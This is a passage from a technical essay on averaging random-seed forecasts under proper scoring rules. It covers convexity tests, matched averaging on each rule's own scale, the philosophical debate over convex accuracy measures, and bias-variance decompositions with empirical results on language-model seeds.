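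Averaging over more seeds makes this worse. Suppose that each seed is equally likely to give a forecast of 0.02 or 0.20, and that the event happens. The expected loss is 0.869 with one seed and 0.873 with two, and it rises towards 0.877 as the number of seeds grows. This is consistent with Mattei and Garreau's theorem on non-convex losses.

The cause is the length of the arrow, which is greatest at 0 and 1 and smallest at 0.5. Raising a low forecast increases the probability given to the event and also shortens the arrow, so if the event happens, equal steps reduce the loss by increasing amounts. Moving from 0.02 to 0.11 cuts the loss by 0.102, and moving from 0.11 to 0.20 cuts it by 0.120. The loss curve therefore bends downwards at low forecasts. The philosopher James Joyce gives the exact limits in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). The curve bends downwards below (7 − √17)/8, or about 0.36,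 if the event happens, and above (1 + √17)/8, or about 0.64, if it doesn't.

Joyce also lists a family of strictly proper power rules, one for each number *z* above 1, and some of these are non-convex like the spherical loss. The loss is (*z* − 1)*p*ᶻ if the event does not happen, and the same amount plus 1 − *zp*ᶻ⁻¹ if it does. Setting *z* = 2 gives the Brier loss. The rules are convex for *z* up to 2, but for any larger *z* the curve bends downwards at low forecasts.

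When *z* = 3 and the event happens, a forecast of *p* has a loss of 2*p*³ − 3*p*² + 1. Two seeds that forecast 0 and 0.2 have losses of 1 and 0.896, an average of 0.948, while their averaged forecast of 0.1 has a higher loss of 0.972.

### A test for convexity

For smooth yes-or-no losses, a simple test separates the convex rules from the others. Write *L*₁(*p*) for the loss of a forecast *p* if the event happens and *L*₀(*p*) for its loss if the event fails. If the rule is proper, a forecaster who believes *p* can't do better than to report *p*, so the slope of the expected loss is zero there:

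*p* *L*₁′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *L*₀′(*p*) = 0.

Rearranging this equation gives

−*L*₁′(*p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = *L*₀′(*p*) ÷ *p*.

The common value of the two sides is the rule's weight function, *w*(*p*), which determines both loss curves apart from constants. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) attributes this relation to Shuford and colleagues. A proper rule's weight is never negative, and the rule is strictly proper if every interval between 0 and 1, however short, has some weight.

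A smooth curve is convex if its slope never falls. The slope of *L*₀ at *c* is *c w*(*c*), and the slope of *L*₁ is −(1 − *c*)*w*(*c*). A proper loss is therefore convex under both outcomes exactly when *c w*(*c*) never falls and (1 − *c*)*w*(*c*) never rises as *c* goes from 0 to 1. Taking derivatives and dividing by *w*(*c*) turns these two conditions into the test that Reid and Williamson state:

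−1/*c* ≤ *w*′(*c*)/*w*(*c*) ≤ 1/(1 − *c*) for every *c* between 0 and 1.

So the weight may change with *c*, but not too quickly. Strict propriety requires only that the weight be positive and does not limit how fast it changes.

| Loss | *w*(*c*) | *w*′(*c*)/*w*(*c*) | Where the test holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 0 | everywhere |
| Log | 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) | 1/(1 − *c*) − 1/*c* | everywhere |
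| Spherical | 1/(*c*² + (1 − *c*)²)^(3/2) | 3(1 − 2*c*)/(*c*² + (1 − *c*)²) | from 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Power rule, *z* = 3 | 6*c* | 1/*c* | from 0.5 upwards |

The Brier loss passes because its ratio is zero, which lies between the negative lower limit and the positive upper limit. The log loss also passes. Its ratio is the sum of the two limits, which lies between them because they have opposite signs. The spherical loss fails at low forecasts; at *c* = 0.1, its ratio is 2.93, well above the upper limit of 1.11.

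A quicker check uses the weight at two points. If the loss is convex, (1 − *c*)*w*(*c*) never rises, so the weight at 0 must be at least half the weight at 0.5. By symmetry, the same holds at 1. The spherical weight is 1 at both ends, which is less than half its value of 2.83 at 0.5, so the spherical loss can't be convex. In *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, Painsky and Wornell (2018) integrate the convexity test to get similar bounds on the weight at every *c*.

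A weight function can stay within such limits on *w* and still change too sharply at some point, so a loss that satisfies them still has to pass the test on *w*′/*w*. Reid and Williamson presented the limits as equivalent to convexity, but Reid, Williamson and Sun (2012) say in *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* that they are only a necessary condition.

The test also supports the converse of the false claim. Reid and Williamson prove that a convex proper loss must be strictly proper, leaving aside the trivial case of a loss that is the same for every forecast. If the weight were zero at some point inside the interval, *c w*(*c*) would have to be zero everywhere below that point and (1 − *c*)*w*(*c*) everywhere above it, which would make the loss trivial.

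Reid and Williamson also ask which convex proper loss is closest to plain accuracy, whose weight is a single spike at 0.5. They find the loss whose weight is half the smaller of 1/*c* and 1/(1 − *c*), scaled so that the weight at 0.5 is 1. The weight falls to one half at 0 and 1, the lowest value the test permits. If the event happens, the loss is a straight line for forecasts below 0.5, so the averaged forecast of seeds at 0.02 and 0.20 has the same loss as the mean of their individual losses.

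A rule that fails the test does so when forecasts are averaged as probabilities. But Reid, Williamson and Sun show that any smooth proper loss becomes convex when the forecasts are re-expressed on a suitable scale. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) confirms that the spherical rule has the property needed to average forecasts on such a scale.

### Convexity near the true chance

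Even under a non-convex rule, averaging usually helps in expectation if the seeds are reasonably accurate. Let *π* be the true chance of the event. The slope of the expected loss at a report *p* is

*π* *L*₁′(*p*) + (1 − *π*) *L*₀′(*p*) = (*p* − *π*) *w*(*p*),

and differentiating again gives its second derivative,

*w*(*p*) + (*p* − *π*) *w*′(*p*).

At *p* = *π* the second term vanishes, leaving *w*(*π*). If the weight is positive and smooth, the second derivative is positive at the true chance and for some distance on either side. Within that range the expected loss is convex, so Jensen's inequality applies. Setting *π* to 1 and then to 0 gives the two halves of the convexity test, because a forecast can be furthest from the true chance when the outcome is certain.

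How wide the safe range is depends on the rule. For the spherical loss, the second derivative can be negative only if the distance between *p* and *π* is more than

(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) ÷ (3 |1 − 2*p*|),

and this is never less than 1/3. So if every seed is within 1/3 of the true chance, the average has an expected spherical loss no higher than the mean single-seed loss. For the power rule with *z* = 3, the second derivative is 12*p* − 6*π*, which makes averaging safe as long as every seed gives the event at least half its true chance.

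Averaging thus hurts in expectation under the spherical loss only if at least one seed's forecast is far from the true chance and the seeds' errors do not cancel. The expected loss of a strictly proper rule is lowest at the true chance, so if some seeds are far too high, others are far too low, and their average equals the true chance, no seed can do better than the average. In the example, the average does worse only when *π* is above 0.46, where the seeds are too low by at least 0.44 and 0.26, and their average by at least 0.35.

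Seeds of one training recipe can make such errors because they share their data. But averaging would raise a model's spherical loss over a whole test set only if the model made large errors of this kind on many questions.

For seeds that differ slightly, the expected gap is approximately half their variance times the second derivative of the loss at their average. The Brier loss has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, so its gap equals the variance, in agreement with the exact identity. For the spherical loss at the seeds' average of 0.11, the second derivative is 1.83 if the event is certain not to happen and −2.20 if it is certain to happen. The variance of the two seeds is 0.0081, so the approximation gives gaps of 0.0074 and −0.0089, close to the exact figures of 0.0075 and −0.0088.

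Strict propriety does guarantee that averaging helps when the averaged forecast equals the true chance of the event. Suppose that, among the questions on which the two seeds give 0.02 and 0.20, the event happens 11% of the time. The average, 0.11, is then the true chance, so every other report has a higher expected loss by the definition of a strictly proper rule. The expected spherical loss is 0.103 for the average, compared with a mean of 0.109 for the seeds. This argument doesn't rely on convexity, but it applies only when the average is right.

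Every proper rule also gives a weaker guarantee, that the average's expected loss is never greater than the worst seed's. The slope of the expected loss is (*p* − *π*)*w*(*p*), so the expected loss never falls as *p* moves away from the true chance *π*. The guarantee follows because the average lies between the lowest and the highest seed.

### The weight function as a spread of decisions

A theorem that Mark Schervish proved in 1989 gives the weight function a practical meaning. Levinstein uses the theorem to argue that the right scoring rule for a credence depends on the decisions the credence will guide.

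In Levinstein's example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Without one, she loses 4 units of utility if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. With one, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. The umbrella therefore leaves her 3 units better off in rain and 2 worse off in dry weather, so she should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5. Her choice depends only on whether her credence exceeds this threshold, so credences of 0.41 and 0.99 lead to the same action.

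Any choice between two actions that depends on one event has such a threshold, *c*. After rescaling, the loss is 1 − *c* for failing to act when the event happens and *c* for acting when it doesn't. Like plain accuracy, this loss is proper but not strictly proper.

Someone who forms a credence today may not know which choices it will have to guide. The function *w* therefore gives each possible threshold a weight equal to the probability density of facing a choice with that threshold times the expected stakes of such a choice. By Schervish's theorem, the expected loss from acting on the credence is a proper score, and it is strictly proper if almost every threshold has positive weight. Levinstein assumes that the person maximises expected utility and that the credence doesn't directly affect the event or the value of the outcomes.

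The three common rules suit different expectations about future choices. The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally, which suits someone who expects to be offered a bet at a price drawn uniformly at random. The log loss puts most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which matter for insurance decisions. Levinstein notes that credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 that a house will burn down justify very different spending on insurance. The spherical loss puts most weight on thresholds near 0.5, which suits choices that depend on whether an event is more likely than not.

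This reading also explains the counterexample. Suppose the event happens. The seed at 0.20 leads to more correct decisions than the average of 0.11, at thresholds between 0.11 and 0.20, while the seed at 0.02 leads to more wrong ones, at thresholds between 0.02 and 0.11. A wrong decision at threshold *c* adds a loss of 1 − *c*, weighted by *w*(*c*), so averaging helps if (1 − *c*)*w*(*c*) is larger over the lower range. Under the spherical loss, averaging hurts because the weight rises so steeply towards 0.5 that this product is larger over the upper range.

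A rule with a single fixed threshold puts all its weight at one point, so averaging is no longer protected even near the true chance. Suppose three seeds forecast 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and either kind of mistake loses 0.5. The average forecast is 0.57, which leads to action. If the event doesn't happen, the average loses 0.5, while only one of the three seeds makes that mistake, so their mean loss is 0.17. If the event happens, the average loses nothing and the seeds' mean loss is 0.33. Averaging therefore does worse in expectation whenever the true chance is below 0.5. At a true chance of 0.45, its expected loss is 0.275, against 0.242 for the seeds, although two of the three seeds are within 0.05 of the truth and the average is off by only 0.12. Plain accuracy uses the same threshold, which is why averaging affects it so erratically.

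Non-convex losses may be common in practice. Levinstein doubts that any everyday decision about rain depends on whether a credence is on the correct side of 0.05 or 0.95, and says that for a house fire, credences of one in a million and one in ten million are equivalent in practice. In both cases the weight becomes negligible near the ends of the scale. A convex loss can't have such a weight, because its weight at 0 must be at least half its weight at 0.5. If Levinstein is right about these decisions, the losses that matter to many users of a forecast are non-convex, and the benefit of averaging for those users depends on the seeds being roughly right.

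### Should a measure of accuracy be convex?

Philosophers have argued about convexity for a different reason. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), Joyce tried to show that credences should obey the laws of probability because this brings them closer to the truth. He proved that for any set of credences that breaks those laws, some set that obeys them is closer to the truth however the world turns out. The proof needs assumptions about how to measure distance from the truth. One is that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either.

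Joyce defended this condition with the slogan that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Moving from one set to the other means making the same change twice. He argued that if the first change does not improve accuracy, repeating it should not either.

Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replied that the argument does not establish the condition. His counterexample is the absolute-value measure, which adds up the distances between the credences and the truth. Suppose that two statements are both false. One person has a credence of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and another has the reverse. Someone halfway between them, with a credence of 0.5 in each statement, has the same total error as they do, which is 1. Joyce's condition requires the halfway position to be better, so the measure violates it. The measure still satisfies the principle behind the slogan, because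 under it a change that fails to help never helps when repeated.

Maher considers the absolute-value measure natural. If a student scores 92, 98 and 97 out of 100 on three exams, we would naturally add the shortfalls to get 13, without squaring them first. Richard Pettigrew agrees in his survey of this debate, *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023), that Joyce's reasoning supports only a weaker condition, in which the halfway position is no worse. Maher had already proved that this weaker condition is not enough for Joyce's theorem.

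Joyce's 1998 condition differs from the convexity that Jensen's inequality requires, because it compares only credences that are equally inaccurate. On a single yes-or-no question with the outcome fixed, a strictly proper loss gives different forecasts different scores. No two forecasts are then equally inaccurate, so the spherical loss satisfies the condition automatically.

Over several questions, the condition can fail. Suppose that two events both happen, and that one seed gave them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20 while another gave them 0.20 and 0.02. Each seed has a total spherical loss of 1.737, but the average forecast, 0.11 for each event, has a total of 1.755, so the spherical loss violates the condition. A measure can also satisfy the condition but fail Jensen's inequality, as the square root of the straight-line distance between the forecasts and the outcomes does. The point halfway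 between two points equally far from the target is always closer to it. But if one forecast is exactly right and another is at distance 1, their mean loss is 0.5, while the forecast halfway between them has a loss of 0.71.

Maher's objection gives no reason to avoid seed averaging. The measure Maher defends is convex, so averaging never hurts under it, though averaging never helps on a single yes-or-no question either.

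In the 2009 essay, Joyce accepted some of the criticism of the original axioms but rejected the absolute-value measure. With a fair die, the correct credence that any particular face will come up is 1/6. Holding that credence for all six faces gives an average absolute error of 10/36, however the die lands. Holding a credence of 0 for all six gives an average error of only 1/6, although it amounts to being certain that no face will come up. The absolute-value measure is a poor measure of accuracy because it always scores these contradictory credences as more accurate than the correct ones.

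Joyce also gave a new argument for convexity, this time for the form that compares any two sets of credences, as Jensen's inequality does. An urn holds nine white balls and one black ball, and a person has a credence of 0.1 that the ball drawn will be black. The ball drawn is black, but only an adviser knows this. The adviser must decide whether to recommend a pill that is equally likely to raise or lower the person's credence by 0.01. On average, the pill increases the Brier loss but reduces the spherical loss, because the spherical loss curve is concave at 0.1. Joyce suggests that a measure of accuracy should not reward random changes of opinion unconnected to the evidence.

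The pill adds random variation to a credence around a fixed average, just as the choice of seed does to a model's forecast. So Joyce's question is close to asking whether a good loss could ever favour one random seed over the average of many.

Joyce acknowledges that supporters of strict propriety can say the person should refuse the pill under the spherical loss too, because by the person's own credences it does more harm than good. The second derivative formula confirms this, since the second derivative is positive (*w*(0.1), or about 1.35) when the report and the true chance are both 0.1. Joyce replies that the pill would in fact still have been the better choice, and that people should not have to wonder whether a random process would improve their beliefs. He leaves the convexity requirement optional.

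The answer from propriety seems stronger when the credence matches the evidence, as it does here. The adviser favours the pill only because of information that the person lacks, and the obvious advice given that information would be to raise the credence. But the answer depends on 0.1 being a good credence. If the urn held mostly black balls and the person had misjudged it, the pill would lower the expected spherical loss, and the person could not tell this from their own credences. A developer whose seeds may share a large error is in a similar position, which is a practical reason to prefer a convex loss, whichever philosophical account of accuracy is best.

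Later accounts mostly don't assume convexity. According to the Encyclopedia survey, two sets of conditions published in 2010, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and the other by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia, each single out the Brier loss, which is convex. Pettigrew objects that the first set assumes ordinary straight-line distance without giving a reason to prefer it. A more recent account by Williams and Pettigrew starts from calibration. If someone must give the same credence to every statement in a set, the most accurate choice should be the fraction of the statements that are true. Together with continuity and the requirement that inaccuracy add up across statements, this condition picks out all the continuous, additive, strictly proper measures, which include the spherical loss.

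## The averaging method that fits each scoring rule

Averaging the seeds on a different scale fixes the failure of plain averaging under the spherical loss. Every continuous strictly proper rule defines a scale on which its loss is convex under both outcomes, so averaging on that scale never gives a loss above the mean single-seed loss. The reduction in loss is also the same whether or not the event happens, which is true of plain averaging only under the Brier loss.

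### One convex function for each rule

In 1971 Leonard Savage showed that a single convex function determines a proper scoring rule. This function, *G*(*q*), is minus the expected loss of a forecaster who believes *q* and reports it. It is *G*(*q*) = −*q*(1 − *q*) for the Brier loss and *G*(*q*) = *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*) for the log loss.

To see why *G* is convex, fix a report *p* and let the belief *q* vary. Minus the expected loss is then −*q* *L*₁(*p*) − (1 − *q*) *L*₀(*p*), which is a straight line in *q*, so every report has its own line. Under a strictly proper rule the honest report does best at each belief, which makes *G* the upper edge of all these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. The line for the report *p* touches the edge only at *q* = *p*, so it is the tangent there. Its slope is

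*g*(*p*) = *L*₀(*p*) − *L*₁(*p*),

the extra loss that the forecaster suffers if the event fails instead of happening. The height of the tangent is −*L*₀(*p*) at *q* = 0 and −*L*₁(*p*) at *q* = 1. Anyone who has the curve can therefore recover both losses:

*L*₀(*p*) = *p g*(*p*) − *G*(*p*) and *L*₁(*p*) = *L*₀(*p*) − *g*(*p*).

The tangent at *p* lies below the curve at every other belief *q*. The vertical distance between them at *q* is the Bregman divergence *D*(*q*, *p*), which is the expected extra loss from reporting *p* when the chance is *q*. It equals (*q* − *p*)² for the Brier loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log loss. Swapping *q* and *p* usually changes its value.

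### Averaging on the rule's own scale

The function *g* supplies the scale. The matched average is the forecast *p̂* for which

*g*(*p̂*) = the mean of *g*(*p*ₖ) over the seeds.

Because *G* is strictly convex, *g* rises continuously, so exactly one forecast satisfies this equation, and it lies between the lowest and highest seed forecasts. The only exception is under log loss when the seed forecasts include both 0 and 1, because the average would then require adding minus infinity to plus infinity.

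For the Brier loss, *g*(*p*) = 2*p* − 1. Averaging these values and solving for *p̂* gives the arithmetic mean. For the log loss, *g*(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds, so the matched average is the log-odds average. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden say they believe they are the first to point out that this matching pairs the two most studied scoring rules with the two most studied ways of combining forecasts.

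The slope of *g* is the weight function *w*, so the scale stretches most where the rule puts the most weight on precision. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 are 2.3 apart in log-odds but only 0.018 apart on the Brier scale, which runs from −1 to 1.

The proof that matched averaging helps uses the convex conjugate of *G*, which is the function

*C*(*z*) = the maximum over *p* of [*zp* − *G*(*p*)].

The expression in brackets has slope *z* − *g*(*p*), so it reaches its maximum at the forecast for which *g*(*p*) = *z*. Its value there is *p g*(*p*) − *G*(*p*), which is *L*₀(*p*). If the event happens, the loss is lower by *g*(*p*), or *z*. With *y* = 1 or 0 for the outcome, both cases fit one formula:

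loss = *C*(*z*) − *yz*.

Now let the seeds have the values *z*ₖ, with mean *z̄*. The terms *yz*ₖ average to *yz̄*, which is exactly the term in the loss of the matched average. It cancels, leaving

mean single-seed loss − loss of *p̂* = the mean of *C*(*z*ₖ) − *C*(*z̄*).

*C* is convex because it is a maximum of straight lines in *z*, so the right-hand side is at least zero by Jensen's inequality. It is zero only if all the seeds agree. The outcome *y* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gain is the same for either outcome.

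For the log loss, *C*(*z*) = ln(1 + *e*ᶻ), which machine-learning researchers call softplus. *Beyond Interaction Capacity* (2026), a paper on predicting clicks on advertisements or links, derives the log-loss case in this form. The seeds at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 have log-odds of 0.405, 0.847 and 2.944. Their mean is 1.399, which corresponds to a probability of 0.802. *C* averages 1.705 over the three seeds, and *C*(1.399) is 1.620, so the gain is 0.086.

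For the spherical loss, *g*(*p*) is 2*p* − 1 divided by the length of the vector (*p*, 1 − *p*). The seeds at 0.02 and 0.20 have *g* values of −0.979 and −0.728, and the mean of these values corresponds to a forecast of about 0.122.

| Loss and seeds | Plain average | Gain if event happens | Gain if event fails | Matched average | Gain either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier: 0.6, 0.7, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.0217 | 0.0217 | 0.75 | 0.0217 |
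| Log: 0.6, 0.7, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.319 | 0.802 | 0.086 |
| Spherical: 0.02, 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.0088 | 0.0075 | 0.122 | 0.0056 |

The averaging method has to match the scoring rule. If the event does not happen, the log-odds average of 0.802 has a Brier loss of 0.643, above the mean single-seed loss of 0.584.

Neyman and Roughgarden also give a geometric method for the spherical rule. It scales each seed's arrow to length 1, averages the arrows' end points, and adds the same amount to both coordinates until the result again has length 1. It then rescales the result so that its coordinates sum to 1. In the example, the two end points average to (0.1315, 0.9850), and the shift is 0.0056. The shift equals the gain because the spherical loss is one minus a coordinate of the length-1 arrow.

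### The largest guaranteed gain

Any forecast reported in place of a random seed has one gain if the event happens and another if it doesn't. The smaller of the two is its guaranteed gain. Neyman and Roughgarden prove, in their max-min result, that the matched average has a larger guaranteed gain than any other forecast.

To prove this, suppose another forecast had a guaranteed gain at least as large. The matched average gains the same amount under every outcome, so the other forecast's loss would never be higher than the matched average's. A forecaster who believed *p̂* could then report the other forecast without increasing their expected loss, which a strictly proper rule doesn't allow.

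The result is easier to see on a graph of *G*. The average of the tangents at the seeds' forecasts is a straight line below the curve, and its heights at 0 and 1 are minus the mean single-seed losses. If we move this line straight up until it touches *G*, the point of contact is the matched average. The distance moved is the gain, which is the same at 0 and 1 because the line's slope doesn't change.

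Neyman and Roughgarden describe an agent who owes a client a forecast and hires several experts to make it. The client pays the agent by a proper rule, and the agent pays each expert a share of what that expert's own forecast would have earned under the same rule. By reporting the matched average, the agent makes a guaranteed profit that is the same whatever the outcome. Chun and Shachter had already shown in 2011, for events with two outcomes, that experts whom a client pays directly by one rule can collude by all reporting the matched average, and that they then collect more in total, whatever happens, than if they had each reported their own forecast.

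The formula *C*(*z*) − *yz* also helps with choosing weights. A weighted matched average uses a weighted mean of the *z*ₖ, so its loss is a convex function of the weights. Neyman and Roughgarden use this convexity to learn the weights by adjusting them slightly after each outcome. If the rule is bounded, the total excess loss over the best fixed weights in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, so the excess per question shrinks towards zero. With plain averaging or log-odds averaging, the loss is convex in the weights under some rules but not others.

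With three or more outcomes, *g* is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and a matched average may not exist. A matched average exists for every set of seeds exactly when the possible values of *g* form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The Brier, log and spherical rules meet this condition.

Under the power rules with *z* above 2, matched averaging can fail to give valid probabilities. When *z* = 3, there are three outcomes, and the losses for each outcome are added up, matched averaging means averaging the squares of the probabilities, adding the same constant to all three averages, and taking square roots, with the constant chosen so that the roots sum to 1. If one seed is certain of the first outcome and another is certain of the second, the squares average to ½, ½ and 0, and the roots of these sum to 1.41. The constant would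 have to be negative to lower that sum to 1, so the third probability would be the square root of a negative number.

For such cases Neyman and Roughgarden propose the forecast *x* with the smallest mean value of *D*(*x*, *p*ₖ), which agrees with the matched average whenever one exists. In the example, this forecast is (½, ½, 0). It still beats the mean single seed, by 0.75 under each of the first two outcomes and by 1.5 under the third, so the gain is no longer constant.

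### Bias and variance beyond squared error

The scale *g* also extends the formula for the expected Brier loss of *K* seeds, in which a shared error stays constant and a variance term shrinks. Fix the question and the training data, let the seed vary at random, and let *π* be the event's true chance. Define the central forecast *m̂* by setting *g*(*m̂*) equal to the mean of *g* over all possible seeds. The expected loss of one seed is then the sum of three parts:

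- Noise: −*G*(*π*), the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true chance
- Bias: *D*(*π*, *m̂*), the expected extra loss from reporting the central forecast
- Variance: the mean of *D*(*m̂*, *P*), where *P* is a random seed's forecast

The argument is in the earlier proof. For every outcome, the mean loss of a random seed exceeds the loss of *m̂* by the Jensen gap in *C*, which is the variance. The expected loss of *m̂* is the noise plus the bias, by the definition of *D*.

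Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves the decomposition for all Bregman divergences. The note had been on Pfau's website since 2013. In it, Pfau credits Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) with essentially the same result for proper scoring rules. According to Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, losses outside a slightly generalised Bregman family have no clean decomposition of this kind.

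Pfau defined the central forecast as the solution to a minimisation problem, which made it hard to work with. Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, rewrote it as an ordinary mean on the scale *g*. Averaging *K* independent seeds on that scale does not change the expected value of *g*, so *m̂* and the bias stay the same, while the variance falls. For the Brier loss the variance is *V*/*K*, as before. For other smooth rules it is roughly proportional to 1/*K* when the seeds differ only slightly.

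Averaging probabilities can move the central forecast. Adlam and colleagues show this for the log loss with a training recipe whose seeds each give 0.8 or 0.6 with equal chance. The plain average of two seeds is then 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6, with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼. The bias and variance below assume a true chance of 1 or 0, so the noise is zero.

| Forecast | Central forecast | Bias if event happens | Bias if event fails | Variance |
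|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed | 0.710 | 0.342 | 1.238 | 0.0246 |
| Log-odds average of two | 0.710 | 0.342 | 1.238 | 0.0123 |
| Plain average of two | 0.705 | 0.349 | 1.221 | 0.0124 |

Both methods halve the variance. Plain averaging also pulls the central forecast towards 0.5, which increases the bias if the event happens and reduces it if it doesn't. In both cases, its total expected loss is still lower than a single seed's, by Jensen's inequality.

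The training data are random too, but most developers have only one training set. Adlam and colleagues prove that varying only the seed overestimates the bias on average, and underestimates the variance by the same amount, relative to their values over all possible training sets. An error that all seeds share because of an unlucky training set therefore counts as bias here.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (Gruber, 2025) extends the decomposition from probabilities to general distributions, such as those of models that generate images or text. Gruber uses the variance term to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. A developer can estimate this term from several models' forecasts as the mean of *C*(*z*ₖ) minus *C*(*z̄*), without knowing any outcomes. When Gruber corrupted the images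 given to a classifier, this measure could reveal unfamiliar inputs better than the probability the classifier gave to its top answer. The variance measures how much the models disagree, so it can be small even when they are wrong, because an error they share appears only in the bias.

### Arithmetic or log-odds averaging under log loss

In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) identify a family of averaging methods that guarantee a log loss no higher than the mean single-seed loss, with plain averaging at one end and log-odds averaging at the other. These methods are power means. A power mean of order *r* raises the seeds' probabilities for each outcome to the power *r*, averages them, takes the *r*th root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Order 1 is plain averaging, and the limit as *r* approaches 0 is log-odds averaging.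 The guarantee holds for every order from 0 to 1 and for no others.

The running example shows why order 0 is safe. The seeds' geometric means are 0.736 for the event happening and 0.182 for it not happening, and their log losses equal the mean single-seed losses. These means sum to only 0.918, so rescaling them to sum to 1 raises both and lowers the log loss by −ln 0.918, or 0.086, under either outcome. On the same three seeds, orders outside the range can do worse than the mean single-seed loss. Order −1, the harmonic mean, gives a forecast of 0.862, and its loss if the event doesn't happen is 1.978, compared with a mean single-seed loss of 1.705. Order 2 gives 0.725, and its loss if the event happens is 0.322, compared with 0.306.

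Neither end of the safe range has the lower loss on every outcome. If the event happens, the log-odds average of 0.802 has a loss of 0.221, compared with 0.288 for the plain average. If it doesn't happen, the plain average has the lower loss, 1.386 compared with 1.620. The log-odds average has the lower expected loss only if the true chance of the event is above about 0.777. Under a strictly proper rule, no forecast can match or beat a different one on every outcome.

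Plain averaging is much safer when one seed gives the actual outcome a probability near zero. Suppose the seed at 0.95 had given 0.999999. The plain average would rise only from 0.75 to 0.767, but the log-odds average would rise from 0.802 to 0.993. If the event then didn't happen, the plain average would have a log loss of 1.46 and the log-odds average 5.03, only slightly below the mean single-seed loss of 5.31. A seed at exactly 1 would make the log-odds average 1 (unless another seed were at 0), and the log-odds average would have an infinite loss if the event didn't happen.

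Plain averaging also limits how far the log loss can rise above the best seed's, while log-odds averaging does not. The plain average of *K* probabilities is at least 1/*K* of the largest, so its log loss is at most ln *K* above the best seed's, or 1.10 for three seeds.

Log-odds averaging preserves confidence better than plain averaging. If all the seeds' forecasts are on the same side of 0.5, their log-odds average is at least as far from 0.5 as their plain average. For example, seeds at 0.9 and 0.99 have a plain average of 0.945 and a log-odds average of 0.968. Log-odds averaging also loses less confidence when a run fails. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* counts a failed run of its forecasting system as a forecast of 0.5. If four runs give 0.95 and one fails, the plain average drops to 0.86 but the log-odds average only to 0.91. But log-odds averaging did not consistently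 outperform plain averaging in that system's repeated runs.

Which average is closer to the true chance depends on how the seeds' forecasts relate to it. If one seed's forecast is the true chance, and each seed is equally likely to be that one, then the overall chance of the event is the plain average of the forecasts. Reporting that average is therefore best under every proper rule, including the log rule.

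*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a situation in which log-odds averaging is exact. Two models hold separate pieces of evidence, each of which justifies odds of 4 to 1, but both models are overconfident and report 16 to 1. Starting from even odds, the two pieces of evidence together justify 16 to 1, which is also the log-odds average of the two reports. The overconfidence makes up for averaging the log-odds when they should be added. Models trained from different seeds seldom fit this description because they learn from the same data.

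*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combines models that each receive only one kind of input, such as sound or images. On one dataset, averaging the models' logits, the raw scores from which they compute log probabilities, gave higher accuracy than averaging their probabilities at every ensemble size from two to eight. Calibrating the models before averaging their probabilities reduced the difference. The comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show which average has the lower log loss.

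In *Ensembling over Classifiers*, Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared plain and log-odds averaging under log loss for seeds of one recipe. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, and estimated the bias and variance from 20 draws of each ensemble size. Both methods reduced the variance by similar amounts. Log-odds averaging left the bias almost unchanged, as the theory predicts, but plain averaging reduced it and so had the lower log loss on both datasets.

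The theory allows the bias to move either way, so this advantage is an empirical finding. A likely explanation is that the networks were overconfident. In the example with seeds at 0.8 and 0.6, plain averaging lowers the bias if the event happens less than about 71% of the time, when the central forecast of 0.710 is too high. If a recipe's seeds were underconfident, plain averaging would add to the bias by pulling the forecast towards 0.5, and log-odds averaging could score better.

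## How much seed averaging gains in trained models

Because the Brier and log losses are convex, an averaged forecast never has a higher loss than its seeds have on average. The size of the gain depends on how much the seeds disagree. Most measurements come from language models, which forecast the next token (a word or part of a word). A page of text provides hundreds of these forecasts with known outcomes.

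### Where seeds disagree

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five seeds at each of the five model sizes in the PolyPythias collection, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At 4,662 points in a text, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of seeds, which is the extra log loss to expect from one seed if the other is right.

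During training, the seeds converge, diverge, and then converge again. For the first 16 steps, every model spreads its probability almost evenly over all tokens, so the seeds start out similar. Between steps 16 and 256 they become much more similar, because each learns how common every token is and largely ignores the context. They then diverge sharply until about step 2,000 as they begin to use the context in different ways, although every model's loss keeps falling. After that they slowly converge again, with the larger models converging faster and the smallest finishing about as far apart as they were before training. The pattern was broadly the same on a task with only two outcomes, picking the grammatical sentence from a pair.

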